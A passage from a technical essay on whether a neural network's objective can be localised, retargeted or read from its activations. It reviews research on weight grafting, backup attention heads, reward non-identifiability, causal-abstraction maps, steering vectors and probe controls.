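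Shard theory's main weakness is that it has no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network. This makes it hard to say what result would refute the theory, although Turner later looked for context-dependent goals in a maze-solving agent.

### Looking in the weights

If a constant goal exists only in the weights, researchers can compare the weights before and after training. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, did this for skills. They started with RoBERTa, an early language model, and gave it further training (fine-tuning) on 13 tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. They then asked how few of the changed weights were enough to reproduce the new skill. Their method, called grafting, builds a model with the weights

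θ_graft = θ_pre + γ ⊙ (θ_ft − θ_pre)

where θ_pre and θ_ft are the weights before and after fine-tuning. The mask γ has a 1 for each weight that takes its new value and a 0 for each that keeps its old one, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Gradient descent chooses the mask so that the grafted model does well on the task.

Panigrahi and colleagues found that about 0.01% of the weights, fewer than 8,500, recovered more than 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance. Picking the weights that had changed most worked much worse. When they trained one model on several tasks together, the regions for different tasks hardly overlapped, though similar tasks overlapped more.

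This looks like strong evidence against the second view, but the result depends on how the model was trained. Small grafts performed badly when the model was trained with AdamW, a popular alternative to the plain gradient descent used in the main experiments. They worked with AdamW once a penalty discouraged the weights from moving far from their original values. So a skill can be concentrated or spread out depending on the training method, and there may be no general answer for neural networks. A small graft also doesn't imply a small subspace of activations if its few thousand weights are scattered across many layers.

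*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) finds concentrated skills without comparing weights. It traces each of four capabilities in six models to a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Disabling those heads badly damaged the capability and left others largely intact, and the effect was stronger in larger models. But a capability combines knowing what to do with being able to do it, so a model that can no longer do arithmetic hasn't necessarily lost the goal of answering correctly.

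An alignment researcher made an early attempt to isolate an agent's goal by keeping everything else fixed. The plan was to train the agent on reward A until it understood its environment well, then on an unrelated reward B in the same environment. If the agent's knowledge hardly changed in the second stage, the difference between its weights before and after that stage should mostly reflect the new objective.

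The researcher concluded that this approach doesn't work. It assumes that the agent works out its behaviour afresh from its knowledge and its objective. If the weights also store behaviour directly, as in shard theory, the second stage changes that stored behaviour too. The agent may also come to represent some parts of the environment in more detail and others in less.

Another test used arithmetic on weight differences. If adding the difference makes an agent pursue B, subtracting it from the original agent might make it avoid B. The subtraction damaged the agent's general competence, so the researcher briefly retrained it on A, but the agent showed no sign of avoiding B. The researcher attributed this result to the test's assumption that weights and objectives are linearly related, so that reversing a change to the weights reverses the change in the goal.

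A later model of goal learning suggests that the test could fail even if the relation were linear. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the value an agent gives an object is φ · *Sw*, where φ lists the object's features, *w* contains the learned weights and *S* determines how much each feature counts. Training on a goal moves *w* to the nearest point at which the goal object's value reaches a fixed level. This also raises the value of objects that share features with the goal.

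For example, suppose the cheese is yellow and edible, φ = (1, 1), and the gem is yellow but not edible, φ = (1, 0). Let colour count double and let the fixed level be 1, so that an object's value is 2φ₁*w*₁ + φ₂*w*₂. Starting from zero, training on the cheese gives *w* = (0.4, 0.2), which makes the cheese worth 1 and the gem 0.8. Further training on the gem gives *w* = (0.5, 0.2), which raises the gem to 1 and the cheese to 1.2. The difference between the two stages, (0.1, 0), affects only the weight on colour, which the gem and the cheese share. Subtracting it from the cheese agent lowers the gem's value to 0.6 and the cheese's to 0.8, so the agent would still approach both.

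The researcher also suggested training copies of the agent on several unrelated rewards and averaging the changes, hoping the side effects would cancel out. Only side effects that differ between the copies would cancel. Every copy would probably lose some of the habits that served reward A, and the average would still contain that loss. Researchers have since tested more directly whether the goal moves with the weights, by transplanting weights between agents trained to play the survival game Craftax.

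### Backups and counterweights

An objective that has its own subspace might still appear distributed, because networks often compensate when researchers remove part of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a seven-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They disabled one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. Often a later attention layer then contributed more to the model's original answer. Other late layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less.

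For layers in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model learned to compensate without dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues therefore ruled out an earlier proposal, that networks learn to compensate because of dropout, as a general explanation.

Backup components can almost completely hide the importance of the components they replace. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave the small language model GPT-2 sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". Three attention heads play a large part in producing the right name. Removing all three only reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one from 2.57 to 2.29, because the contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57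 to 1.68.

A completely dormant backup looks the same as an irrelevant component while the main heads are working. Gong and colleagues therefore measure the damage from removing each head, both before and after removing the main heads, and rank the heads by how much the damage increases. This ranking scored 0.94 at picking out the known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the best method that left the main heads in place scored 0.67. A test of necessity could therefore miss both a goal's subspace and its backup.

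"Backup" may be the wrong word, though. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts don't switch on in response to damage. They were already pushing against the main signal, and removing the signal releases them. To test this, they varied the signal gradually while four language models judged statements true or false. Their formula for a compensating part's contribution is

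*E*(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for the signal from the opposite statement. If own is 0.2 and γ is −0.5, the part contributes −0.3 normally and 0.2 when the signal is neutral. Seen only before and after the removal, it seems to have come to the rescue, but its response was a straight line all along. Of the 81 parts they tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and the fitted lines also predicted contributions at intermediate signal strengths that hadn't gone into the fit.

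Their evidence comes mostly from true-or-false judgements, but some of the earlier results fit it. The eight heads in GPT-2 already contributed 0.57 before researchers removed any heads, and their contribution grew step by step as researchers removed more of the main heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes both processes in another small model. As ten heads that retrieve information were removed one by one, the response from backup heads grew and other heads gradually stopped suppressing the answer.

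Ahmad and colleagues also found that one or two neurons in each model accounted for slightly more than half of its verdict. This is hard to classify as either concentrated or spread out, because swapping only those neurons would have a large effect but still leave almost half of the verdict to other mechanisms.

Networks also compensate when nothing has been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. When the team changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. They suggest that this may be why researchers have to amplify a feature so heavily to steer a model. If later layers also partly undo an edit to a goal, the edit's weak effect is poor evidence that the rest of the goal is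 elsewhere in the network.

None of these experiments involved an objective, and redundancy could affect objectives in two ways. A network might have several mechanisms that all read the same target, in which case disabling one would change little, but swapping the target would redirect them all. Or it might have several copies of the target, so that after a swap in one place the others would still contain the old one. Only having several copies is a serious problem for the first view. Removing components one at a time can't distinguish the two cases, but swapping the suspected copies separately and then together could.

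### Agents whose goals change

Defenders of the first view can accept much of this for agents with a constant goal, but reply that an agent whose goal changes between runs does need a variable to represent it. Some designs include one. In *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026), one network converts the current state *S* and the goal *G* into an encoding *Z* = φ(*S*, *G*), and another chooses actions from *S* and *Z*. When the agent is in use, a higher-level network supplies encodings of subgoals directly, so swapping the goal is part of the system's normal operation.

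Even here, *Z* may not represent only the goal, because it also depends on the state. It could encode "the target is on the left" instead of "the target is the key", so copying it from a different maze might send the agent the wrong way. Similarly, in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), agents received goals made up of conditions on the objects around them. The module that processed the goal also represented whether one condition or several still had to change, which depends on the situation as well as the goal.

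These designers gave the goal its own input and module, whereas a language model receives its task mixed in with the rest of the prompt and may represent it in several places. The reply also doesn't establish everything Wentworth's proposal needs, because a network could use its goal variable only to choose between one set of heuristics for keys and another for gems, with no general search to retarget.

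## The case that the internals do not fix one answer

On the third view, even a thorough examination of a network may not settle what its objective is, because incompatible accounts may fit all the evidence equally well. People who think the objective sits in one subspace, and those who think it is spread over many mechanisms, expect such an examination to settle the question. The arguments for the third view begin with the network's behaviour and then turn to its internals.

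### Different rewards, same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning can recover at most a class of reward functions from an agent's actions, because of a result that Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. Let *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) be the reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and arriving in state *s*′. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state, and define

*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

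The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much less a reward counts if it comes one step later. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) explain in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that this change, known as potential shaping, preserves the optimal ways of acting in every environment, provided Φ is zero in any state that ends the task. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) adds that the task must either continue indefinitely or end in a state the agent can't leave.

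The proof is to add up the discounted extra rewards along any route. The term for step *t* is γ^(*t*+1)Φ(*s*_(*t*+1)) − γ^*t*Φ(*s*_*t*). The positive part at each step cancels the negative part at the next, so the sum is −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the agent started.

Suppose an agent can take one step to a gem worth 2, or step into a side room and from there reach some cheese worth 8. The task ends when it reaches either object, and γ is 0.5. The cheese route is worth 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4, so the agent takes it. Let Φ be 10 in the side room and 0 everywhere else. Under *R*′, entering the side room earns 0 + 0.5 × 10 − 0 = 5 and reaching the cheese earns 8 + 0 − 10 = −2, so the route is still worth 5 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4. But *R* rewards the agent for reaching the cheese, while *R*′ rewards it for entering the side room and penalizes it for reaching the cheese. Under *R*′, the agent goes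 on to the cheese only because each step it stays in the room earns −5.

Looking inside the agent might not reveal which reward it uses. If the agent computes the value of being in the side room, it gets 8 under *R* and −2 under *R*′, so a researcher who found that number could tell which reward the agent uses. But to choose an action, the agent only needs the differences in value between its options, and these are the same under both rewards. In the side room, for example, taking the cheese beats going back by 6 under either reward. If the network computes only these differences, nothing in it is evidence for *R* over *R*′.

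Skalse and colleagues list further changes to the reward that behaviour can't reveal. For example, if a lever delivers cheese or a gem with equal probability, the agent values the lever equally whether it gets 10 for cheese and nothing for the gem, or the reverse. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis to continuous states and actions, for agents that favour better actions without always choosing the best one. Even when the environment's dynamics are fixed, behaviour determines the reward only up to potential shaping and reward changes in situations the agent has no chance of reaching.

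Much of this ambiguity is arguably harmless. Skalse and colleagues point out that it causes no problem if all the compatible rewards lead to the same result in the intended application. Potential shaping can't turn a cheese-seeker into a gem-seeker. If someone emptied the side room and locked its exit, the later penalties for staying there would exactly cancel the bonus for entering. *R* and *R*′ therefore seem to be two ways of writing one objective, much like *u* and 2*u* + 3.

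This is true only while the discount factor γ stays the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that rewards which are equivalent under one discount factor can differ under another. If γ drops to 0.1, an agent with reward *R* takes the gem, because the cheese route is worth only 0.8. An agent with reward *R*′, with its values unchanged, still goes through the side room, which is worth 5 + 0.1 × (−2) = 4.8. So *R* and *R*′ count as different objectives if anyone might later lower the agent's discount factor.

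More observations can narrow the class. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) discusses a result by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that, under certain conditions, optimal behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant. The result fails if shaping can produce the same alternative reward in both environments. It always can if the reward may depend on where a step leads, as in the cheese example, because the same Φ then works in every environment. A unique answer therefore requires both a second environment and an assumption about the form of the reward.

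All this assumes that the observer knows how the agent expects the world to respond to its actions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) drop that assumption in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B to produce as many good outcomes as possible. It has learned exactly how both work in its training population, where A helps 40% of patients and B helps 60%. They ask which one it would choose for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a good level.

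Two models of the world agree on everything in the training data but not on these patients. In one, treatment A helps 20% of them and treatment B helps 80%. In the other, A helps 80% and B helps 40%. Two AIs with the same goal and the same record could therefore make opposite choices. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a choice. Ruling one out is easier if the new condition was common in training. Here the observer can conclude from the data only that the AI's estimate of B's advantage lies between −40 and 80 percentage points, so they can't rule out either treatment.

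An observer is often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that several attributions may predict a model's behaviour equally well, and that there may be no fact about which is correct, although it doesn't conclude that beliefs are meaningless. Still, the two medical AIs differ internally, so a researcher who could read their models of the world could tell them apart. The third view holds only if ambiguity remains after researchers have looked inside.

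### Maps that can find anything

DAS only considers rotations of a layer's activations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function as the alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction the test is almost empty. For any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions, there is an alignment map under which every interchange intervention has the effect that the algorithm predicts. The assumptions are:

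- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer. (Sutter and colleagues prove that this almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding.)
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The algorithm fits into the network, with its steps in the right order and at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
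- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. Because every input has its own activation, the map can recover the input, calculate the value that the algorithm's variable should have, and store it in a separate coordinate. The spare coordinates keep track of everything else. After a swap, the reversed map has to turn the edited coordinates back into an activation. It can return one that leads to the output the algorithm predicts, so the map performs the algorithm's computation for the network.

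An agent that has memorised four answers illustrates the problem. It has one active neuron and one unused neuron. The key is on the left and the gem on the right, or vice versa.

| Active neuron | Instruction | Key's side | Memorised move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fetch the key | left | left |
| 2 | fetch the gem | left | right |
| 3 | fetch the key | right | right |
| 4 | fetch the gem | right | left |

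An unrestricted map can translate each value of the neuron into the instruction and the key's side. If the base is 2 and the source is 3, swapping the goal changes "gem, key on the left" into "key, key on the left", which translates back to 1, and the agent correctly goes left. All the other swaps work too, so the IIA is 100%, although the agent has only a list of answers. A rotation can't achieve this, because it would leave the active neuron somewhere between 2 and 3, where the agent still goes right unless it does something odd between those values.

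Sutter and colleagues used a reversible neural network as the alignment map and varied its size. Their first task, comparing two pairs of objects, came from the original DAS experiments. With rotations, IIA again fell in the deeper layers. With the flexible maps, it was almost perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the network combines its intermediate results. With the most flexible map, IIA was over 80% even on networks with random weights.

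The next experiment used Pythia, a family of language models, and sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. The model has to supply the recipient's name. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the same order both times. The flexible maps reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models of every size, even though these models can't do the task and so don't meet the theorem's last assumption.

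Simpler maps became sufficient as training proceeded. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, started to master the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was almost perfect from the beginning, while one- and two-layer maps became perfect only later. Rotations came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their score roughly followed the model's own accuracy.

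This is a good argument for restricting the maps to linear ones. A rotation's score depends on what the model has learned, whereas the most flexible map's score hardly does. Sutter and colleagues find this argument appealing but say they can't justify it formally. They also note that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task. They advise using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear representations, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

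Another reply is to test the maps on new cases. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on other inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) centre their defence on generalisation. They compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that physical systems trivially implement computations if the mapping is loose enough. Geiger and colleagues are willing to accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm for which there is a map, because the map lets an experimenter control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network's behaviour.

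On their account, a good explanation also predicts what will happen in untested cases. Suppose a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. If the explanation is that she first judges whether each pair matches, she should be able to do the same with pairs of arrows, provided she can tell up from down. The agent with four memorised answers fails this standard. Its map attributes a goal to it, which suggests that it should find the key in a new maze, but it has no answer for one.

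Geiger and colleagues find linear maps plausible because later parts of a system can easily use information that is linearly readable. They also know of no variable that a pretrained language model has been shown to use in a non-linear form. But they expect the right restriction on the maps to differ between kinds of systems and tasks, so linear maps may not always be the right choice.

### Two algorithms in one network

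Even strict limits on the alignment map don't guarantee a unique answer. Méloux and colleagues examined networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true.

The agent that fetches a key or a gem has to solve the same problem. It should go right if exactly one of the statements "the goal is the gem" and "the key is on the right" is true. One algorithm stores the goal and compares it with the layout. Another has one detector for "gem wanted, key on the left" and one for "key wanted, key on the right", and goes right if either is active. Wentworth hopes to find the first algorithm, while the second looks more like the separate triggers of shard theory. If both algorithms fit one network, the dispute between those views has no answer for that network.

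Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for XOR against a network and found that both aligned perfectly with it, in 159 ways altogether. They also worked in the opposite direction, looking first for circuits, or parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, and then for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. They found 85 circuits, with an average of about 536 interpretations each.

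As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the possible explanations to one either.

These networks are tiny and their tasks are artificial, so the counts are weak evidence of how many explanations a language model has. Language models also learn a huge number of tasks, which might reduce the number of explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number fell as they added gates, up to about four, perhaps because the network had fewer neurons available for each gate. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone,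 so scale by itself doesn't seem to narrow the explanations to one.

Méloux and colleagues discuss a more pragmatic reply, that explanations need to be useful but not unique. If an alignment has a perfect IIA, swapping its variables has the predicted effect on the tested inputs. Someone who only wants to send the agent to the gem could therefore use either the goal variable or the two detectors, whichever is more convenient. The choice matters more to someone who wants to know how the agent would behave in a new environment or after more training, because the two accounts may lead to different predictions there. If they do, observing the agent under those conditions is also a way to decide between them.

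### Steering vectors with passengers

Researchers often steer a language model by adding a vector to its activations, and then treat the vector's direction as the model's representation of a concept such as honesty. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue that successful steering can't justify this interpretation, because infinitely many other vectors would have the same effect.

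Let *J* be the matrix of how fast each output score changes as each neuron's activation changes. Adding a small vector *v* to the activations changes the outputs by about *Jv*. If *Jv*₀ = 0, then *v*₀ is in the null space of *J*, and *J*(*v* + *v*₀) = *Jv*. For instance, suppose a single output changes by 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ when three neurons change by (*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃). Adding *v* = (1, 0, 0) raises the output by 2. Adding *v*₀ = (1, −2, 5) has no effect, so adding *v* + *v*₀ = (2, −2, 5) also raises it by 2, although this vector points in a very different direction from *v*.

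The algebra is correct, but it holds exactly only while the later layers respond linearly. *J* also varies from prompt to prompt, so *v*₀ would have to be inert for every prompt. A large model has far more output scores than neurons in a layer, so nothing guarantees that such a *v*₀ exists. Experiments would have to show whether there are many inert directions.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested steering vectors for five traits, including formality, sentiment and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Each vector was the average difference between activations on 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They added a random vector at right angles to each steering vector and used classifiers to rate how strongly the model's text showed the trait. They measured how much the addition changed the ratings with Cohen's *d*, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of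 the scores. They treated anything under 0.2 as negligible, and the average was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen.

They also estimated that the null space takes up about 94% of the dimensions in Llama and 86–88% in Qwen. These figures don't come from *J*. They count the directions in which activations hardly varied over 200 prompts, and a direction in which activations rarely vary may still have a large effect when someone pushes them along it. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't checked whether the two kinds of inert direction coincide. (The percentages don't match their own formula either, which would give over 98% for Llama and 93–94% for Qwen.)

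Even if the inert directions exist, they are weak evidence for the third view. In the vector *v* + *v*₀, *v* produces the whole effect and *v*₀ adds nothing. This non-uniqueness is harmless, like adding an unused direction to a subspace that already works, and a researcher could remove it by choosing the shortest vector that has the effect. A real alternative to *v* would have to steer the model without relying on *v*.

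The experiment may not even show that the random vectors have no effect. They had a length of 1, so they were a minor addition if the steering vector was much longer. In a separate test, Venkatesh and Kurapath made the two equally long and measured how much the model's next-token scores changed. Adding the random vector changed the scores by 54–84% as much as steering did in Llama, and by 85–105% as much in Qwen. They stress that this is less than the change from replacing the steering vector with a random one, but directions in the null space should have changed the scores by almost nothing.

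Venkatesh and Kurapath came closer to a real alternative when they compared each steering vector with one obtained from the direction in which activations varied most. The two vectors for a trait were often nearly at right angles, and for sentiment in Llama they pointed in partly opposite directions, yet *d* was always below 0.27. These effect sizes compare one steered text with another, not steered text with unsteered text, so the result is impressive only if both vectors clearly changed the trait. Two vectors that both left sentiment unchanged would also have a *d* near zero, which would more easily explain why partly opposite vectors seemed to do the same thing. Venkatesh and Kurapath plot the trait scores at steering strengths from 0 to 3 and state that steering works reliably, but they don't give an effect size for steering against no steering.

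Their results also vary more than the averages suggest. In a test of different kinds of prompt, adding the random vector produced a *d* of about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the familiar prompts. They attribute this to noisy classifiers, but if the classifiers are that noisy, a small *d* elsewhere is weak evidence of a small effect.

### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks produces similar false discoveries, and it separates four ways in which an explanation can fail. A search for an objective could suffer from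 any of them:

- *Estimation error*: the subspace changes with the random seed or the sample of mazes.
- *Misspecification*: even the best candidate fits badly, for instance because the researcher considered only small subspaces and the objective is spread out.
- *Non-identifiability*: several incompatible accounts fit equally well.
- *A mismatch between measurement and claim*: the researcher shows that a probe can read the goal and reports that the network computes it.

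The third view is about non-identifiability, and the other failures are easily mistaken for evidence of it. For example, two searches may return different subspaces simply because there is too little data. The comparison of steering vectors may not measure the right thing, since a small difference between two steered texts doesn't show that the two vectors steer equally well.

According to the paper, non-identifiability has two main sources. *Underspecification* means that many models fit the same data. It mostly affects probes and other methods that predict without intervening, and the remedy is to allow fewer explanations, for instance by limiting how complex a probe can be. *Overdetermination* means that several mechanisms in the network are each sufficient for the behaviour. It mostly affects causal methods, and the remedy is to run more tests on the network, usually with more precise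 interventions.

For example, suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. If a researcher disables either neuron alone by setting it to 0, the output is still always correct, so "A does it", "B does it" and "both do it" all fit. A preference for simple explanations eliminates only "both do it", which is the right answer. But if the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the output becomes 1, which rules out "B does it". Setting B to 1 instead rules out "A does it", leaving only "both do it".

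Extra tests like these can never increase the number of explanations that fit perfectly. In a large network, it is hard to know which tests to run, because some backup mechanisms may operate only in certain contexts.

The paper also recommends checking for false discoveries by running the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. If *n* of *B* random copies score at least as well as the trained network, the *p*-value is (1 + *n*)/(1 + *B*). Twenty copies are enough for a *p*-value just under 0.05 if none of them scores that well.

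This control changes some familiar conclusions. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. In a small Pythia model, much of the information probes found about the locations of places was already in the vectors for the place names before the first layer. The trained layers added a little, and their advantage over random layers was clear by the last layers.

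Sutter and colleagues' most flexible maps would fail the same control, because they score just as well on untrained models as on trained ones. Passing it would show that a result depends on what the network learned, but not that the result is unique, because two incompatible accounts of the same trained network could both pass.

Some researchers believe that each network implements one particular algorithm, and they may think this answers the third view. The paper replies that even if they are right, they need evidence that singles out that algorithm, so they face the same problem. According to the paper, whether there is one best answer depends on both the network and the question, which specifies which interventions the explanation must predict, which explanations are allowed, and how errors count.

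A search for an objective could fix all three in advance. It might look for the smallest linear subspace where swapping the contents redirects the agent, require the swaps to work in unfamiliar mazes, and swap suspected copies of the goal both separately and together. Requiring the smallest subspace excludes directions that don't affect the agent's behaviour, and testing in new mazes exposes maps that only fit their training examples. Where it matters how the agent weighs future rewards, the tests would also have to vary that weighting, or they could not distinguish rewards like *R* and *R*′. If several candidates still pass, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of choosing one arbitrarily.

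## Does being able to read an objective show that the network uses it?

Readability is the easiest of the five tests to run, because it requires only a network's activations and a label for each one. It is also the least useful for distinguishing the three views, because a probe could succeed under any of them.

### Training and scoring a probe

To train a probe for the agent that fetches a key or a gem, a researcher runs the agent many times, records the activation *h* at one layer, and labels it with the object named in the instruction. A linear probe computes

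*p* = sigmoid(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *w* · *h* is the sum of the products of matching entries and *p* is the estimated probability that the target is the key. Gradient descent adjusts *w* and *b* so that the correct labels get high probabilities, while the agent's own weights stay frozen. A non-linear probe is usually a small network of its own, called a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

A probe's score is normally its accuracy on runs that it didn't see in training. This accuracy means little without the share of the most common label, because a probe can match that share by always giving that label. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe on BERT to recognise names of people, places and so on. The probe was right 93.5% of the time, but always giving the most common label would have scored 86.1%.

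Like DAS, a probe for the goal needs runs with different goals. If an agent always seeks cheese, researchers have to probe for something else, such as the cheese's location, and infer the goal from how well they can read that location.

### The input already contains the answer

It is tempting to treat a probe's score as the amount of information a network has acquired about its objective. Information theory rules this out. The *mutual information* between the target *T* and the activation *R* is

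*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

where *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the target before anyone looks at the activation, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the key and the gem are equally likely, *H*(*T*) is one bit. The instruction settles the target, so the input carries the whole bit before the network has computed anything. According to the *data-processing inequality*, no computation can add to it: if the network computes *R* from the input *X*, then *I*(*T*; *X*) ≥ *I*(*T*; *R*). A group of alignment researchers who probed maze-solving networks at first called their scores a proxy for mutual information, and withdrew the description when a commenter pointed this out.

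Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that if every sentence has its own activations, the network loses no information, so its activations contain exactly as much information about a property as the sentence does. They also reject the usual preference for simple probes. A probe's loss only gives a lower limit on the mutual information between the activations and the property, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. This measure doesn't distinguish between a probe that finds the property in the activations and one that computes it from them.

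*Conditional probing* (2021) accepts the inequality but concludes that mutual information is the wrong quantity to estimate, because a network can do useful work by making a property easier to extract without adding information. It proposes measuring how much a given kind of probe can extract from the activations beyond what it can extract from a baseline, such as the raw input.

A probe on the raw input is therefore the first control, and it can shrink a result considerably. Pimentel and colleagues found that BERT's activations gave a higher estimate of part-of-speech information than the identity of each word alone in only five of eleven languages. For an objective stated in a prompt, a probe on the words of the instruction would be almost perfect, so we learn nothing about the network by reading the objective from its activations at those words. Reading it at the last token, where the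 model chooses its action, at least shows that the network has carried the objective there.

### Control tasks

A probe that beats the raw input may still have learned the property itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can do well on such a *control task* only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. These are their results for ELMo, an early language model:

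| Probe | Real parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate, but the large MLP could have got most of its score by memorising. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second, perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words.

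The same control can invalidate a result about an objective. Suppose a researcher records an agent in 200 mazes, with 50 runs in each from different starting squares. Each maze has a fixed instruction, which is "key" in half the mazes and "gem" in the other half. The researcher sets aside a random half of the runs for testing and trains a linear probe on the rest to identify the target. The probe is correct in 95% of the test runs.

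For the control, the researcher tosses a coin for each maze and labels all its runs "key" or "gem" based on the result. The same probe, retrained on these labels, scores 94%, even though they have nothing to do with what the agent is seeking. If the layer has 512 neurons, a linear probe has enough weights to memorise almost any assignment of two labels to 200 mazes. The memorised labels carry over between the two halves of the data because every maze appears in both and runs in the same maze produce similar activations. The 95% is then no evidence that the activations represent the target.

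A probe result with low selectivity isn't evidence against it either because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, we can't tell what information the probe has used. The researcher could find out by testing the probe on new mazes, where accuracy on the control would fall to 50% because nothing predicts a new coin toss. Giving both instructions in every maze would be better still, since recognising the maze would no longer help the probe.

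The random labels have to match the shortcut the researcher is worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with earlier states, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control.

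Selectivity can mislead too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a language model itself as the probe, and it scored 74% on random labels. That score would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe, not the representation, can help predict random labels.

A probe can also infer an objective from the agent's behaviour, as an outside observer would, and random labels wouldn't expose this shortcut. Suppose an activation holds only the key's side, *c*, and the agent's next step, *y*, each −1 for left or 1 for right. The gem is always on the opposite side, so the target is the key exactly when *c* and *y* are equal. A non-linear probe can use this rule to identify the target perfectly, even in new mazes, although the layer holds only a map and a decision. A linear probe can't,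 because the average activation is (0, 0) for both targets. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes for objectives, despite the argument for using the most accurate probe.

### Removing what a probe can read

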